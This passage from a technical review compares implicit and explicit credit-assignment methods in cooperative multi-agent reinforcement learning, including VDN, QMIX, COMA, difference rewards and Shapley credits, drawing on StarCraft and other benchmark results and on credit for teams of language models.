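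Recent work on language models gives a small empirical test. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) used credits to decide which contributions to a team's medical discussions were worth learning from. Difference rewards did better than approximate Shapley values at ranking the right answer first or in the top three, and about equally well at ranking it in the top ten. The paper attributes this to Shapley values spreading credit across coalitions and being noisy when the learner samples few orders, while difference rewards single out the decisive turns. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains teams of language models with what it calls Shapley-based credit, but because it finds the full calculation intractable, it measures how much the score falls when it masks out one agent. Under this measure, two agents that supply the same correct answer would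 both get zero credit.

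## Do the credits show what each agent contributed?

Researchers often claim that people can interpret explicit credits but not implicit ones. Li and colleagues, who developed Shapley Counterfactual Credits, write that implicit methods "lack the interpretability for the distributed credits" and that explicit credits can make users less suspicious of trained agents. Li, Cao and colleagues draw the same contrast in their paper on the nucleolus, and *QLLM* (2025) lists limited interpretability as a weakness of mixing networks. The claim matters to anyone who wants to know which agent caused a success or a failure, even if both kinds of credit train agents equally well.

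### Utilities and mixing weights

When both agents in the two-agent game choose by coin toss, VDN's formula gives each of them a utility of −0.75 for A and 3.25 for B. We can't conclude from these utilities that, after (A,B), agent 1 contributed −0.75 and agent 2 contributed 3.25, because, as noted earlier, the formula from Wang, Ren and colleagues also contains constants that only have to sum to zero. The table shows what happens if we add 4 to both of agent 1's utilities and subtract 4 from both of agent 2's.

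| Constants | Agent 1, A | Agent 1, B | Agent 2, A | Agent 2, B | Q_tot at (A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | −0.75 | 3.25 | −0.75 | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| +4 and −4 | 3.25 | 7.25 | −4.75 | −0.75 | 2.5 |

The agents' scores for (A,B) have swapped, so agent 1, which made the mistake, now has the higher one. Q_tot is unchanged at all four joint actions, and both agents still prefer B by 4, so no data could favour one row over the other. The starting values decide which row a learner reaches. Every VDN update adds the same amount to one utility of each agent, so the difference between the agents' totals never changes. A tabular learner reaches the first row if all its utilities start at zero, and the second if agent 1's start at 4 and agent 2's at −4.

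Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that a utility is not an expected return, and QMIX's utilities are even less constrained than VDN's. In the network that fits the example game exactly, each agent has a utility of 0 for A and 1 for B. If we gave agent 1 utilities of 0 and 10 and divided its input weight in the mixing network by ten, every value of Q_tot would stay the same. In VDN, the data determines the gap between an agent's two utilities, but in QMIX even the gap is arbitrary, and only the ranking of the actions is informative.

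Some researchers look for credit in the mixing network instead. *Contrastive Identity-Aware Learning for Multi-Agent Value Decomposition* (2022) defines an agent's credit as ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i, then converts these derivatives into shares that sum to one. The derivative measures only how sensitive Q_tot is to the agent's utility. After (A,B), it is 2.27 for both agents in the QMIX network above, so each gets a share of one half. Yet agent 1's choice left the team 7 worse off than its alternative would have, while agent 2's left the team 1 better off. If agent 1's utilities are stretched to 0 and 10, its derivative falls to 0.227 and the shares become 11% and 89%, although the network makes the same predictions and the agents behave the same. The derivative sets each agent's share of the next training error, which differs from what its last action achieved.

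### Four pairs of credits for one joint action

An explicit method has no free constants, because its formula gives a single number once the learner supplies a critic, a policy or a default action. But different formulas give very different numbers. After (A,B), which earns the team 1, the methods covered so far give these credits.

| Method | Agent 1, who played A | Agent 2, who played B | What the numbers measure |
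|---|---|---|---|
| VDN, constants of zero | −0.75 | 3.25 | The per-agent scores whose sum best fits the rewards in the data |
| COMA | −3.5 | 0.5 | The team's gain compared with the agent tossing a coin, with its partner's action fixed |
| Difference reward, default A | 0 | 1 | The team's gain compared with the agent playing A, with its partner's action fixed |
| Difference reward, default B | −7 | 0 | The team's gain compared with the agent playing B, with its partner's action fixed |

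Agent 1 therefore contributed nothing, reduced the team's reward by 3.5 or reduced it by 7, depending on the comparison. All three explicit credits are correct. Someone who sees only the credit of 0 could easily conclude that agent 1's choice was harmless, even though it lost the team most of the available reward.

None of these methods reliably divides up the reward either. The reward here is 1, but the four pairs of credits sum to 2.5, −3, 1 and −7. The pair that matches, from difference rewards with default A, only happens to do so. After (B,B), the same method gives each agent 7, a total of 14 for a reward of 8. A user who wants shares of the reward needs a rule whose credits always sum to it, such as the Shapley value, which still requires deciding what an absent agent does.

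COMA's credits also change as the agents learn. After (A,B), agent 1's credit for A is −3.5 if it plays A half the time but −0.07 if it plays A 99% of the time. In a longer task, the critic's values also depend on what the teammates are likely to do later, so a change in a teammate's policy can change an agent's credit for the same action. Credits from different stages of training therefore aren't directly comparable.

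These numbers are based on a perfect critic. As shown earlier, a critic that undervalues (B,B) can give agent 1 positive credit for its mistake. Li and colleagues' Shapley credits also rely on a learned critic.

Explicit credits have a clear definition, but a learned critic may estimate them incorrectly. VDN's utility gaps also have a meaning, despite the common claim that implicit credits do not. As shown earlier, with data from the current policies, these gaps match COMA's credits averaged over the teammates' actions. The claim is more accurate for QMIX.

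### Mixing networks that people can read

Several research groups have tried to make implicit credits readable by simplifying the step that combines the utilities. *Qatten* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2020) replaced QMIX's mixing network with weighted sums of the utilities. Its network compares a summary of the whole state with each unit's own features, such as its position, health and type, and gives larger weights to the units that match best. Four "attention heads" do this in parallel, each with its own weights.

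Yang and colleagues plotted the weights during two StarCraft II battles. With five identical marines, the weights were nearly equal, except that the last surviving marine received the highest weight near the end. In a battle with mixed units, one head gave high weights to units that had just fired, and others to units with high health. These patterns show which units the estimate of Q_tot is most sensitive to. But on both maps, a unit's weight does not depend on the action it is about to take, so the weights cannot show whether that action is a good choice.

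*Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (QPD; Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2020) starts from an unrestricted critic and then divides its output among the agents. It follows the critic's inputs from the current step to the end of the episode, adds up how much each input changes the critic's estimate along the way, and credits each agent with the total for its own inputs. Yang and colleagues prove that these shares add up to Q_tot, assuming the value at the end of the episode is zero. They approximate the totals with five points between successive time steps, which worked about as well as 10 or 25 and better than one or two.

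Credits that add up to the right total can still be divided in different ways, and the paper notes that each path gives a different attribution. In the two-agent game where the team earns x + y + 6xy, suppose the path starts with both agents at 0 (action A) and ends with both at 1 (action B). If they move together, each gets a credit of 4. If agent 1 moves first, it gets 1 and agent 2 gets 7, and if agent 2 moves first, the credits are reversed. QPD uses the path that the episode actually took, which is a natural choice but makes an agent's credit for an action depend on what happens afterwards. An agent's inputs also include its observations, so its credit partly reflects what it saw as well as what it did. The evidence for QPD's credits is that agents trained on them won battles.

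Liu, Zhu and Chen (2023), in *NA²Q*, use a mixer that adds one term for each agent and one for each pair:

Q_tot = f_0 + Σ α_i f_i(Q_i) + Σ α_ij f_ij(Q_i, Q_j)

Each f is a small network whose output never falls when an input rises, so IGM holds. Each α is a positive weight computed from the state and from summaries of the agents' histories. Every term depends on at most two utilities, so a researcher can plot it as a curve or a heat map. Adding terms for groups of three improved performance, but those terms are hard to plot, so Liu and colleagues stopped at pairs.

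In one frame of a food-gathering game, two agents had weights of 0.02 and 0.03 on their own terms and 0.10 on their joint term, which Liu and colleagues read as a sign that the agents had learned to cooperate. However, the formula does not determine a unique split. In the two-agent game, each agent's own term could be 0 for A and 1 for B, with a pair term of 6 when both play B and 0 otherwise. Alternatively, the own terms could all be zero, and the pair term could be 0 when both play A, 1 when they play different actions, and 8 when both play B. Both versions fit every payoff and satisfy IGM, but when both agents play B, the first credits the pair with 6 and the second with 8.

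To test whether the explanations were stable, Liu and colleagues trained ten copies of the model from different random seeds on a map where three Stalkers face five Zealots. The curves for each agent's own term varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Training therefore tends to reach the same division of credit, but that division may still differ from the agents' real contributions. In one frame of the same experiment, agent 2 was luring enemies away. Its contribution there was 1.089, and Liu and colleagues describe it as essential. Over whole battles, most of its contributions were negative, which they suggest is because luring enemies got it killed early. Dead units have low utilities, so the credits can make a unit that sacrifices itself for the team appear to have hurt it.

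SHAQ's mixer comes from Shapley theory, and its credits are equal by design when all agents play their best actions. Wang, Gu and colleagues checked the credits on single frames from a predator game:

| Situation | Credits of the two agents |
|---|---|
| Capturing a prey | 4.29 and 4.06 |
| Next to a prey but not capturing it | 3.29 and 3.12 |
| Far from any prey | 2.47 and 2.84 |

The order of the credits is sensible, but agents far from any prey still get more than half as much credit as the agents making a capture. That is reasonable for a value that includes future captures, but it means the credits do not isolate what each agent's current action achieved. Wang, Gu and colleagues also present equal credits for optimal play as support for their theory, but VDN, QMIX and QPLEX also gave nearly equal credits on the small StarCraft map where they tested this.

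*Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis on the same method, compares frames from a harder battle. SHAQ gave almost no credit to a unit that had left the fight. VDN did the same, but the thesis calls this a coincidence. QMIX gave its highest utility to the unit that had left, which the thesis treats as a failure. The level of a QMIX utility is arbitrary, so comparing utilities between units cannot show that QMIX credited any unit wrongly. A few chosen frames, explained after seeing the numbers, are also weak evidence for any of the methods.

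Other designs make more of the system transparent. *MIXRTs* (2022) uses decision trees for the agents and combines their outputs with a weighted sum, and *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* builds its mixer from continued fractions so that it can include larger groups of agents. A readable mixer shows how the model computed Q_tot, but not whether the model's terms match the agents' real effects on the reward. Testing that requires knowing those effects.

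### Checking credits against replayed outcomes

Few researchers have compared learned credits with contributions they could establish independently. Sunehag and colleagues came close when they plotted VDN's utilities in Fetch, but they compared the plot with the game's events only by eye.

Moghaddasi (2026) made a much more direct comparison in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*. In the simulator, FLARE, four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire that spreads at random over a 64×64 grid. Each agent chooses among 20 actions, and the shared reward at each step is the negative of the new burning. The simulator can save its state at any moment, including that of its random number generator, and replay from there with a different action.

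Moghaddasi tested one agent at a saved moment in an episode by trying each of its 20 possible actions while keeping its teammates' actions at that moment fixed. All the agents then followed their trained policies to the end of the episode. Moghaddasi repeated this 16 times, using the same random events for all 20 actions each time, and put each action's average outcome into COMA's formula. This gave a reference credit for each action to compare with the credit from a trained COMA-style critic.

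Sharing the random events matters because luck can easily outweigh the effect of one action. In a separate one-step test, Moghaddasi measured how much burning each agent's firefighting prevented. When the runs with and without the agent's effort used different random events, the variance of the measured credit was 934 times larger than when they shared them, and almost half of the credits were negative, although firefighting can never increase burning in this simulator.

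Moghaddasi graded four critics, each on eight agents at eight moments. All four predicted the team's return well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.91 and 0.95, but their credits were far too large. The typical error was 9 to 16 times the error from giving every action zero credit. At earlier moments in the episode, with 64 replays per action to reduce noise, the ratio was between 20 and 42.

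A critic can predict returns accurately and still estimate credit badly, because credit is a small difference between large numbers. Suppose returns range evenly from 0 to 100 depending on the state of the fire, while one agent's choice changes the return by only 0.1. A critic that is typically off by 3 has an R² of about 0.99, but if its errors differ from one action to the next, they will hide the 0.1 difference. The critic also has to estimate the values of actions that the agents seldom took, a weakness of COMA described earlier.

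The critics also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, with a typical rank correlation of 0.98 to 0.99, even though they received each agent's identity and type. Rankings from untrained critics of the same design were just as similar across agent types, so training had not made the rankings specific to each agent. In 19 to 47 of each critic's 64 cases, all 20 actions led to the same return in every replay, but the critic still gave some actions more credit than others.

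The size of the credits matters less for training than for explanation. The learning algorithm, multi-agent PPO, rescales credits within each batch, so credits that were all 20 times too large would train the agents just as well as correct ones. How the credits rank the actions matters much more, but Moghaddasi could not reliably check that ranking. The results were too noisy even with 256 replays per action, which Moghaddasi tried for one critic.

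The training results suggest that scaling down the critics' credits by a constant factor would not have corrected them. Agents trained on one-step difference rewards from the simulator ended with a burn score of 20.9%, against 26.6% with the shared reward and 27.0% with the critic's credits. The burn score measures how much of the map burned and for how long. Half of the agents trained on the critic's credits had stopped learning because of a limit on their policies' outputs, but removing the limit did not help.

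The simulator's own credits also depend on which comparison is chosen. Two agents that treat the same cells in the same way each get a difference reward of zero, as in the redundant case in the previous section. A firebreak gets no credit for the spread it blocks on later steps, because the replay covers only one step.

The study covers one simulator and one kind of critic, and does not evaluate VDN or QMIX. Seven of the eight moments in its main test came late in the episode. The same replays could be used to evaluate VDN by comparing the differences between an agent's utilities, which do not depend on the free constants. For QMIX, the replays could only be used to check whether each agent ranks its actions correctly.

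## Which family has learned better coordination in experiments?

Few studies check credits directly, so most evidence about credit assignment comes from how well teams play after training. VDN and QMIX have nearly always beaten COMA. But MAPPO, which gives every agent the same advantage and belongs to neither family, has matched or beaten QMIX on many benchmarks. Newer explicit methods have beaten MAPPO on some StarCraft maps.

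### How SMAC scores a team

Most comparisons use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 small battles in StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, and the game's AI controls the enemy. A unit sees up to a distance of 9 but can shoot only up to 6, so it often has to move before it can attack. Teams have between 2 and 27 agents, and each agent has between 7 and 70 actions. Some maps give both sides the same army, others give the enemy extra units, and a few require a particular manoeuvre, such as blocking a narrow passage on *corridor* so that a much larger enemy force cannot surround the team.

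During training, the team receives one reward for damage dealt and enemies killed, with a bonus for winning. Researchers usually score the trained team by its win rate, which does not always rise with the reward. Rashid and colleagues (2020) paused training every 10,000 steps to play 32 battles without exploration, and counted a battle that ran out of time as a loss. With 32 battles, one extra win raises a run's score by about three percentage points, and the median of their five runs can be high even if two runs failed completely.

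### The comparisons from 2020 to 2022

These results are now mostly of historical interest, but they shaped researchers' views of the two families. The following are Rashid and colleagues' final win rates, averaged over the 14 maps.

| Method | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| QMIX | 65 |
| VDN | 53 |
| Independent Q-learning | 31 |
| Hand-written rule: everyone attacks the nearest enemy | 19 |
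| COMA | 18 |

COMA won at most 1% of battles on nine maps, and it beat independent Q-learning on only one. Rashid and colleagues took this as evidence that off-policy, value-based methods need less experience than on-policy policy gradients. This explanation concerns how the methods use data, so it would hold even if COMA's credits were perfect. Their QMIX learner stored the latest 5,000 episodes and trained on 32 of them after every new one, so it used each episode about 32 times. Their COMA learner played eight episodes, made one policy update and discarded the episodes. Rebuilding COMA's critic to resemble QMIX's networks made little difference, so the critic's design probably did not cause the gap.

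*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2020) compared nine methods on 25 tasks with five runs each, and tuned every method on one task per environment. To try to compensate for off-policy methods' reuse of data, it gave on-policy methods ten times as many environment steps. Besides StarCraft, the tasks included Level-Based Foraging, where agents on a grid must often load a food item together, and a robot warehouse, where the team earns a reward only when it delivers a requested shelf. The table gives the best average return during training on four of the tasks. MAA2C is a simpler relative of MAPPO that also uses one shared advantage but can train on each batch only once.

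| Task | VDN | QMIX | COMA | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing a prey | 24.5 | 31.2 | 8.7 | 20.0 | 18.5 |
| StarCraft, ten mixed units against twelve | 18.5 | 18.4 | 7.0 | 10.4 | 17.8 |
| Foraging, 15×15 grid, four agents, five items | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Warehouse, smallest size, four robots | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 32.5 | 49.4 |

COMA was again among the weakest methods, even with ten times the data. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute this to very high variance in its counterfactual advantage. The proof that COMA's baseline lowers variance assumes an exact critic, but in practice COMA calculates credit as the difference between two estimates from a learned critic. MAPPO and MAA2C rely more on the rewards the team received.

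On the warehouse tasks, VDN and QMIX learned nothing. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that value decomposition needs frequent rewards to learn to divide the team value. But independent Q-learning, which has no team value to divide, also failed, as did MADDPG and COMA. All five failing methods depend on learned action values, while the four that succeeded, including two with fully independent agents, use a critic that estimates only the value of a situation. So on these tasks, the choice between implicit and explicit credit mattered less than whether a method needed accurate action values. The extra data may explain part of the on-policy methods' lead, but COMA had it too and still failed.

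Neither family solved Claus and Boutilier's penalty game. Papoudakis and colleagues had agents play it 25 times per episode, so the best possible return was 250 and always playing safe earned 50. All nine methods scored 250 or almost 250 with no penalty, but fell to about 50 when the penalty was 25 or more, as one would expect from relative overgeneralisation.

### A shared advantage catches up

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, challenged the belief that on-policy methods need far more data than off-policy methods. They tested MAPPO on 23 StarCraft maps with six runs each, and allowed both MAPPO and QMIX up to 10 million steps. They tuned both methods with grid searches of equal size. MAPPO's median win rate was at least as high as QMIX's on every map. Most differences were small because both methods won nearly every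 battle on the easier maps, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points on only five.

| Map | MAPPO | Independent PPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 88 | 84 | 9 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 94 | 70 | 39 |
| *corridor* | 100 | 98 | 84 |
| 25 marines a side | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 89 | 88 | 76 |

Independent PPO performed almost as well as MAPPO on most StarCraft maps. Its agents share the team reward, but each agent's critic uses only that agent's observations. Independent PPO has no mechanism for dividing credit among agents, so these results give little support to the idea that a team needs one.

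The advantage was even clearer in short football drills against scripted opponents, where MAPPO scored in 66% to 95% of attempts and QMIX in 3% to 16%. These tests ran for 25 or 50 million steps, with six runs per method. VDN matched MAPPO in two-player Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's hand except their own. Both averaged about 23.8 points out of 25. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.0 and VDN 21.3.

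QMIX's scores changed a great deal between studies. On the *corridor* map, it won 1% of battles in the 2020 study and 84% in the 2021 study. On the map where three Stalkers and five Zealots fight three Stalkers and six Zealots, its win rate rose from 2% to 83%. The later study used a different training budget and different settings, and these increases are larger than most of the gaps between methods within either study.

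This also weakens an argument for explicit credit. Supporters of explicit credit have pointed to hard maps such as that second one, where the Shapley method of Li, Kuang and colleagues won 20% of battles and QMIX won none. But QMIX can win 83% there, so that result is at most evidence that Shapley credits helped the team learn faster early on.

On-policy methods still need long training on hard maps. Yu and colleagues also stopped MAPPO at the step counts used in the paper on RODE, a value-based method that gives agents roles. MAPPO matched or beat RODE on 10 of 14 maps. But on the map with ten mixed units against twelve, it had won only 52% of battles by then, compared with 91% after the full run. A researcher could reasonably conclude after a short training run that QMIX was better than MAPPO, and reach the opposite conclusion after a long one.

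### How little SMAC asks of its agents

High scores on SMAC also require less teamwork than researchers had assumed. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained "blind" agents that could see only the current time step and their own index. These agents cannot react to events, so they can only follow a fixed sequence of actions or choose actions with fixed probabilities. Blind MAPPO agents did as well as sighted ones on several maps, including one with three Stalkers and five Zealots a side. They also won many battles on the maps with 8 marines against 9 and 27 against 30, though far fewer than sighted agents did. At least one of blind MAPPO and blind QMIX learned a good policy on all but four maps.

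The blind agents succeed because SMAC battles start with the same units in the same places every time, and little of what follows is random. Ellis and colleagues also tried to predict a trained QMIX network's joint value after hiding every feature of the state and the observations. When the prediction used only the time step, the typical error was 5% to 10% of the average value for most of the episode, and about 15% at worst.

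The four maps the blind agents failed on are *corridor*; five marines against six; six Hydralisks against eight Zealots; and three Stalkers and five Zealots against three Stalkers and six Zealots. In Yu and colleagues' results, MAPPO averaged 90% on these maps and QMIX 63%, so the shared advantage's lead does not come only from maps where memorising a script is enough. But most of that gap comes from the Hydralisk map, and on the last map the two methods were within two points.

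Ellis and colleagues built a second benchmark, SMACv2, that draws the units and their starting positions at random for every battle, so a fixed script no longer works. An optional setting restricts what agents see. Only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to keep seeing it, and teammates have to infer the enemy's position from that agent's behaviour.

### Results outside StarCraft in 2025

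Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested eleven methods on tasks without an enemy team. Each method had five runs. On a given task, every method had the same number of steps, which ranged from 5 million for games played from images to 100 million for the hardest cooking tasks. The table shows the average returns of five of the methods.

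| Task | QMIX | QPLEX | MAA2C | MAPPO | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 12×12 grid, 2 agents | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Foraging, 30×30 grid, 7 agents | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Warehouse, smallest size, 4 robots, hard mode | 0.0 | 11.7 | 6.9 | 17.1 | 0.0 |
| Overcooked, making soup in a cramped kitchen | 0 | 87 | 287 | 280 | 0 |
| Cooperative Pong, played from images | 200 | 198 | 0 | 13 | 1 |
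| Spread, 4 agents covering 4 landmarks | −1,278 | −767 | −1,190 | −971 | −1,177 |
| Spread, 8 agents covering 8 landmarks | −6,414 | −13,260 | −5,962 | −5,926 | −6,249 |
| Pressure Plate, 6 agents holding doors open | −3,462 | −5,184 | −547 | −494 | −12,360 |

Papadopoulos and colleagues name QPLEX, MAPPO, MAA2C and CDS (a method built on QPLEX that encourages agents to behave differently from one another) as the most consistent methods. This overrates QPLEX, which scored at most 0.01 on four of the seven foraging tasks and had the worst result of all eleven methods on Spread with eight agents. MAPPO and MAA2C also had failures, notably in Pong. COMA was competitive on Spread but one of the weakest methods overall.

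In the 2020 comparison, QMIX had only 4 million steps in the warehouse, so more data might have helped. In the benchmark, it had 40 million steps and still delivered essentially nothing, although the task was harder. QPLEX's runs varied widely, but it did learn to deliver shelves on the smallest map with four robots, which suggests that value decomposition can work when rewards are rare. QMIX also did well on a foraging task with rare rewards, an 8×8 grid with three agents, where it scored 0.94 against 0.64 for MAPPO.

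Larger teams were a clearer obstacle for value decomposition. In Spread, QPLEX had the best score of all eleven methods with four agents and the worst with eight. The foraging results look similar, but the larger teams there also searched larger grids, so team size may not be the only cause.

Value decomposition usually does best with small teams, on tasks such as pursuit, small foraging grids and Pong. A shared advantage usually does better with large teams and large spaces, and in the football drills and the cramped kitchen. Classic COMA does not clearly win on any group of tasks.

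All of the methods failed to find an effective policy on several tasks, including a ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen and a maze game that requires the two agents to stay on opposite sides of the map.

### What else differed between the methods

The same method can perform very differently in two studies. In the warehouse task with four robots on the "small" map, MAPPO averaged a return of 27 in the 2020 benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, also trained MAPPO for 40 million steps on a small four-robot warehouse, but their agents completed 0.12 deliveries per episode. Independent PPO completed 2.7 in their test, compared with a return of about 20 in the earlier one. The task rewards only deliveries, so the two measures should be roughly comparable. Differences in task version, settings or code can evidently outweigh differences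 in credit assignment.

Researchers also tune the methods differently. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned each method on one task per environment and used those settings for the rest. Yu and colleagues gave QMIX as large a hyperparameter search as MAPPO. Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly kept default or published settings, and reported no significant benefit from more tuning in preliminary tests. They also scored each run by its best policy late in training, which favours methods whose performance rises and then falls.

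Papoudakis and colleagues found that sharing parameters helped on average in every environment they tested except the matrix games, and helped most when rewards were rare. A shared network learns from every agent's experience, so it trains on more examples of a rare success. Most of the comparisons in this section let agents share networks, so they provide little evidence about how the two families compare when each agent has its own.

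Methods that reuse old experience, such as QMIX, need fewer simulator steps but more computation per step. In the 2025 benchmark, an average warehouse run took about 46 hours with QMIX and 12 hours with MAPPO for the same number of steps. In image-based games, QMIX was faster, taking about 40 hours to MAPPO's 82. QMIX's sample efficiency is therefore most useful when the simulator is slow or when the agents have to learn from real trials.

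### Changing only the credit rule

The comparisons so far change several things at once. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to a controlled test because it runs every method in the same MAPPO training code, so the methods differ mainly in how they compute each agent's advantage. Each method had five runs, generally of 8 million steps on the SMAC maps and 10 million on SMACv2. The table averages the win rates over the maps.

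| Method | Where each agent's advantage comes from | SMAC, 5 maps (%) | SMACv2, 6 maps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACA | A mixture of individual, group and team comparisons | 97 | 72 |
| MAPPO | One shared team advantage | 91 | 47 |
| Independent PPO | The agent's own critic | 94 | 41 |
| PPO-Mix | The agent's part of a monotonic mixture, as in QMIX | 45 | 44 |
| PPO-Sum | The agent's part of a sum, as in VDN | 54 | 32 |
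| COMA | The agent's counterfactual advantage | 1 | 3 |

The rules taken from VDN and QMIX gave no overall benefit over one shared advantage. PPO-Mix beat MAPPO on two of the three small SMACv2 maps, by five and seven points, but fell behind on all three larger ones. On SMAC, it won only about a quarter of its battles on three maps where MAPPO won at least three quarters. QMIX wins most of its battles on those maps, so the mixing network alone does not explain these losses. PPO-Mix uses the network differently, turning the utilities into advantages for separate policies instead of using them to choose actions.

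Even this test changes more than the credit rule, because PPO-Sum and PPO-Mix need a different kind of critic. In an ablation from the same paper, the variants below all use MACA's attention-based critic and differ only in the baseline they subtract.

| Baseline | 5 marines against 6 (%) | 10 random Protoss units a side (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All three baselines (MACA) | 87 | 76 |
| Whole team only, as in MAPPO | 79 | 56 |
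| Related group only | 71 | 59 |
| Individual only, as in COMA | 1 | 0 |
| Team and group, without the individual baseline | 78 | 62 |

This is the best evidence for explicit credit, since the mixture of baselines beat the shared advantage by 8 and 20 points on two maps, with the same critic and five runs per map. Removing the individual baseline from the mixture lowered performance by 9 and 14 points. The single-baseline variants don't use MACA's search for good mixture weights, so some of the gain may come from that extra tuning.

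COMA's near-zero scores are harder to explain. Relative overgeneralisation, which the MACA paper repeats as a suggested cause, should have made the whole-team variant fail as well, and so should a poor critic. This is because neither an individual nor a whole-team baseline changes the average policy gradient, even when the critic is inaccurate.

Training details could still explain COMA's poor scores. MAPPO's usual code rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size and trains on the same batch several times, and the proof covers neither step. Rescaling could hurt COMA in particular, because its credits are supposed to shrink as a policy settles, and enlarging them again would amplify any noise they contain. Nobody has tested this in these experiments, so the scores show only that COMA's credits work badly in this training code, not that the counterfactual comparison is a poor way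 to assign credit. The on-policy version of DOP supports this narrower conclusion, since it uses COMA's formula with an additive critic and learned well.

The choice of decomposition may matter more in offline learning, where agents train on a fixed record of past play and cannot explore. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared ways of decomposing the team value, learning it and turning it into policies. The decomposition and the way of turning values into policies affected performance most, while the way of learning values had little effect. Nonlinear mixing worked particularly well with a method that imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to the better ones. Because the paper compares decompositions with each other, it doesn't show that implicit methods outperform explicit ones, but it suggests that online results like MAPPO's may not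 carry over to offline training.

### Equal scores and unequal coordination

Returns and win rates are also poor measures of how well agents work together. Cardei and colleagues built a simulation in which agents choose jobs scattered over a map. When two agents clash by picking the same job at once, the nearer one keeps it and the other loses a turn. They trained nine methods, including VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, MAPPO and independent Q-learning, in nine versions of the task with five runs each. Of the 276 pairs of methods that they could compare, 121 had returns within 1% of each other. In 31 of those 121 pairs, one method's agents clashed at least twice as often as the other's, and in 38, one method's agents lost at least twice as many turns.

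The reward in this simulation does not directly penalise such clashes, so the researchers added a penalty and retrained three methods. QMIX's clash rate fell by 12% and independent Q-learning's by 4%, while the returns changed by less than 0.4%. Independent Q-learners still clashed nearly twice as often as QMIX agents. On this measure implicit credit helped coordination, although the benefit was barely reflected in the return.

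The order changed in a foraging task with two agents that could see the whole grid. MAPPO and independent Q-learning had nearly equal returns of 0.98 and 0.99, but the independent learners made 65% fewer failed attempts to load food and collected it 16% faster. A method without any credit assignment coordinated better than one with a centralised critic, at least in a small and fully visible task. These tests did not include COMA, so they cannot show whether explicit credit assignment improves coordination in ways that returns don't measure.

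In some tasks, the score shows whether the agents divided the work. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CTC*, designed four StarCraft II tasks in which the team has to split up. In one, six agents face a lone enemy unit retreating to its base and a group of five attacking the agents' base. The team loses the battle if the lone unit gets home or the attackers take the base, so sending everyone after the same enemies always fails.

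Li, Chen and colleagues tested QMIX and eight methods that encourage agents to specialise, and none of the nine won a battle on any of the four tasks. An extended version of QMIX won some battles on every task after the researchers added a hand-written reward for dividing the work. The researchers therefore had to specify which behaviour deserved credit, whereas a credit-assignment method should learn this from the team reward alone.

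## Which kind of credit is used to train teams of language models?

Many methods that train teams of language models by reinforcement learning give every agent the same credit. Several methods from 2026 instead calculate explicit credit by changing or removing one agent's contribution and measuring the effect on the reward. Implicit credit is rarer. The clearest examples use QMIX-style mixing to teach agents whom to talk to, while the language models that write the messages stay fixed.

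### When an action is a whole message

In a typical team, one language model writes a plan, and a second reads the plan and writes the answer. A program checks the answer, and the team receives a single reward at the end, often 1 or 0. Each action is a whole message, whereas a StarCraft unit picks from a short list of commands.

COMA's baseline averages the critic's values over every action available to an agent, so the critic needs one output per action. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces can write about 10^470 different messages of 100 pieces, which is more outputs than any network can have. Treating each word piece as an action would reduce the number of outputs to 50,000, but the team would then make hundreds or thousands of decisions for one reward. COMA also keeps the teammates' actions fixed while it varies one agent's action. This is the wrong comparison for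 a team that takes turns. If one model writes a plan and a second model answers based on it, a different plan would have led to a different answer.

A critic is also hard to train at this scale. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes centralised critics for language models as computationally demanding and unstable. The usual alternative is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The learner samples several answers to the same prompt and credits each with its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. MAGRPO, the multi-agent version, samples several runs of the whole team and gives every agent in a run the same number, which is a shared advantage computed without a critic. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that MAGRPO does not directly address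 free-riding, where one agent contributes little and is still rewarded.

### Removing an agent

CCPO, by Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, gives each agent the reward that the team earned minus the reward without that agent:

Δ_i = R_joint − R_without i

The baseline depends on the agent's role and on the structure of the team. In the tests, a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver reads it and answers. For the Thinker's baseline, the learner removes the Thinker and has the Solver answer from the prompt alone. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver receives a blend of the team's reward and its solo reward. The blend gives more weight to the team's reward if the Thinker has helped in the past. The learner samples four team runs and four solo answers per prompt. The solo answers raise the number of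 messages from 8 to 12 and double the number of answers to check.

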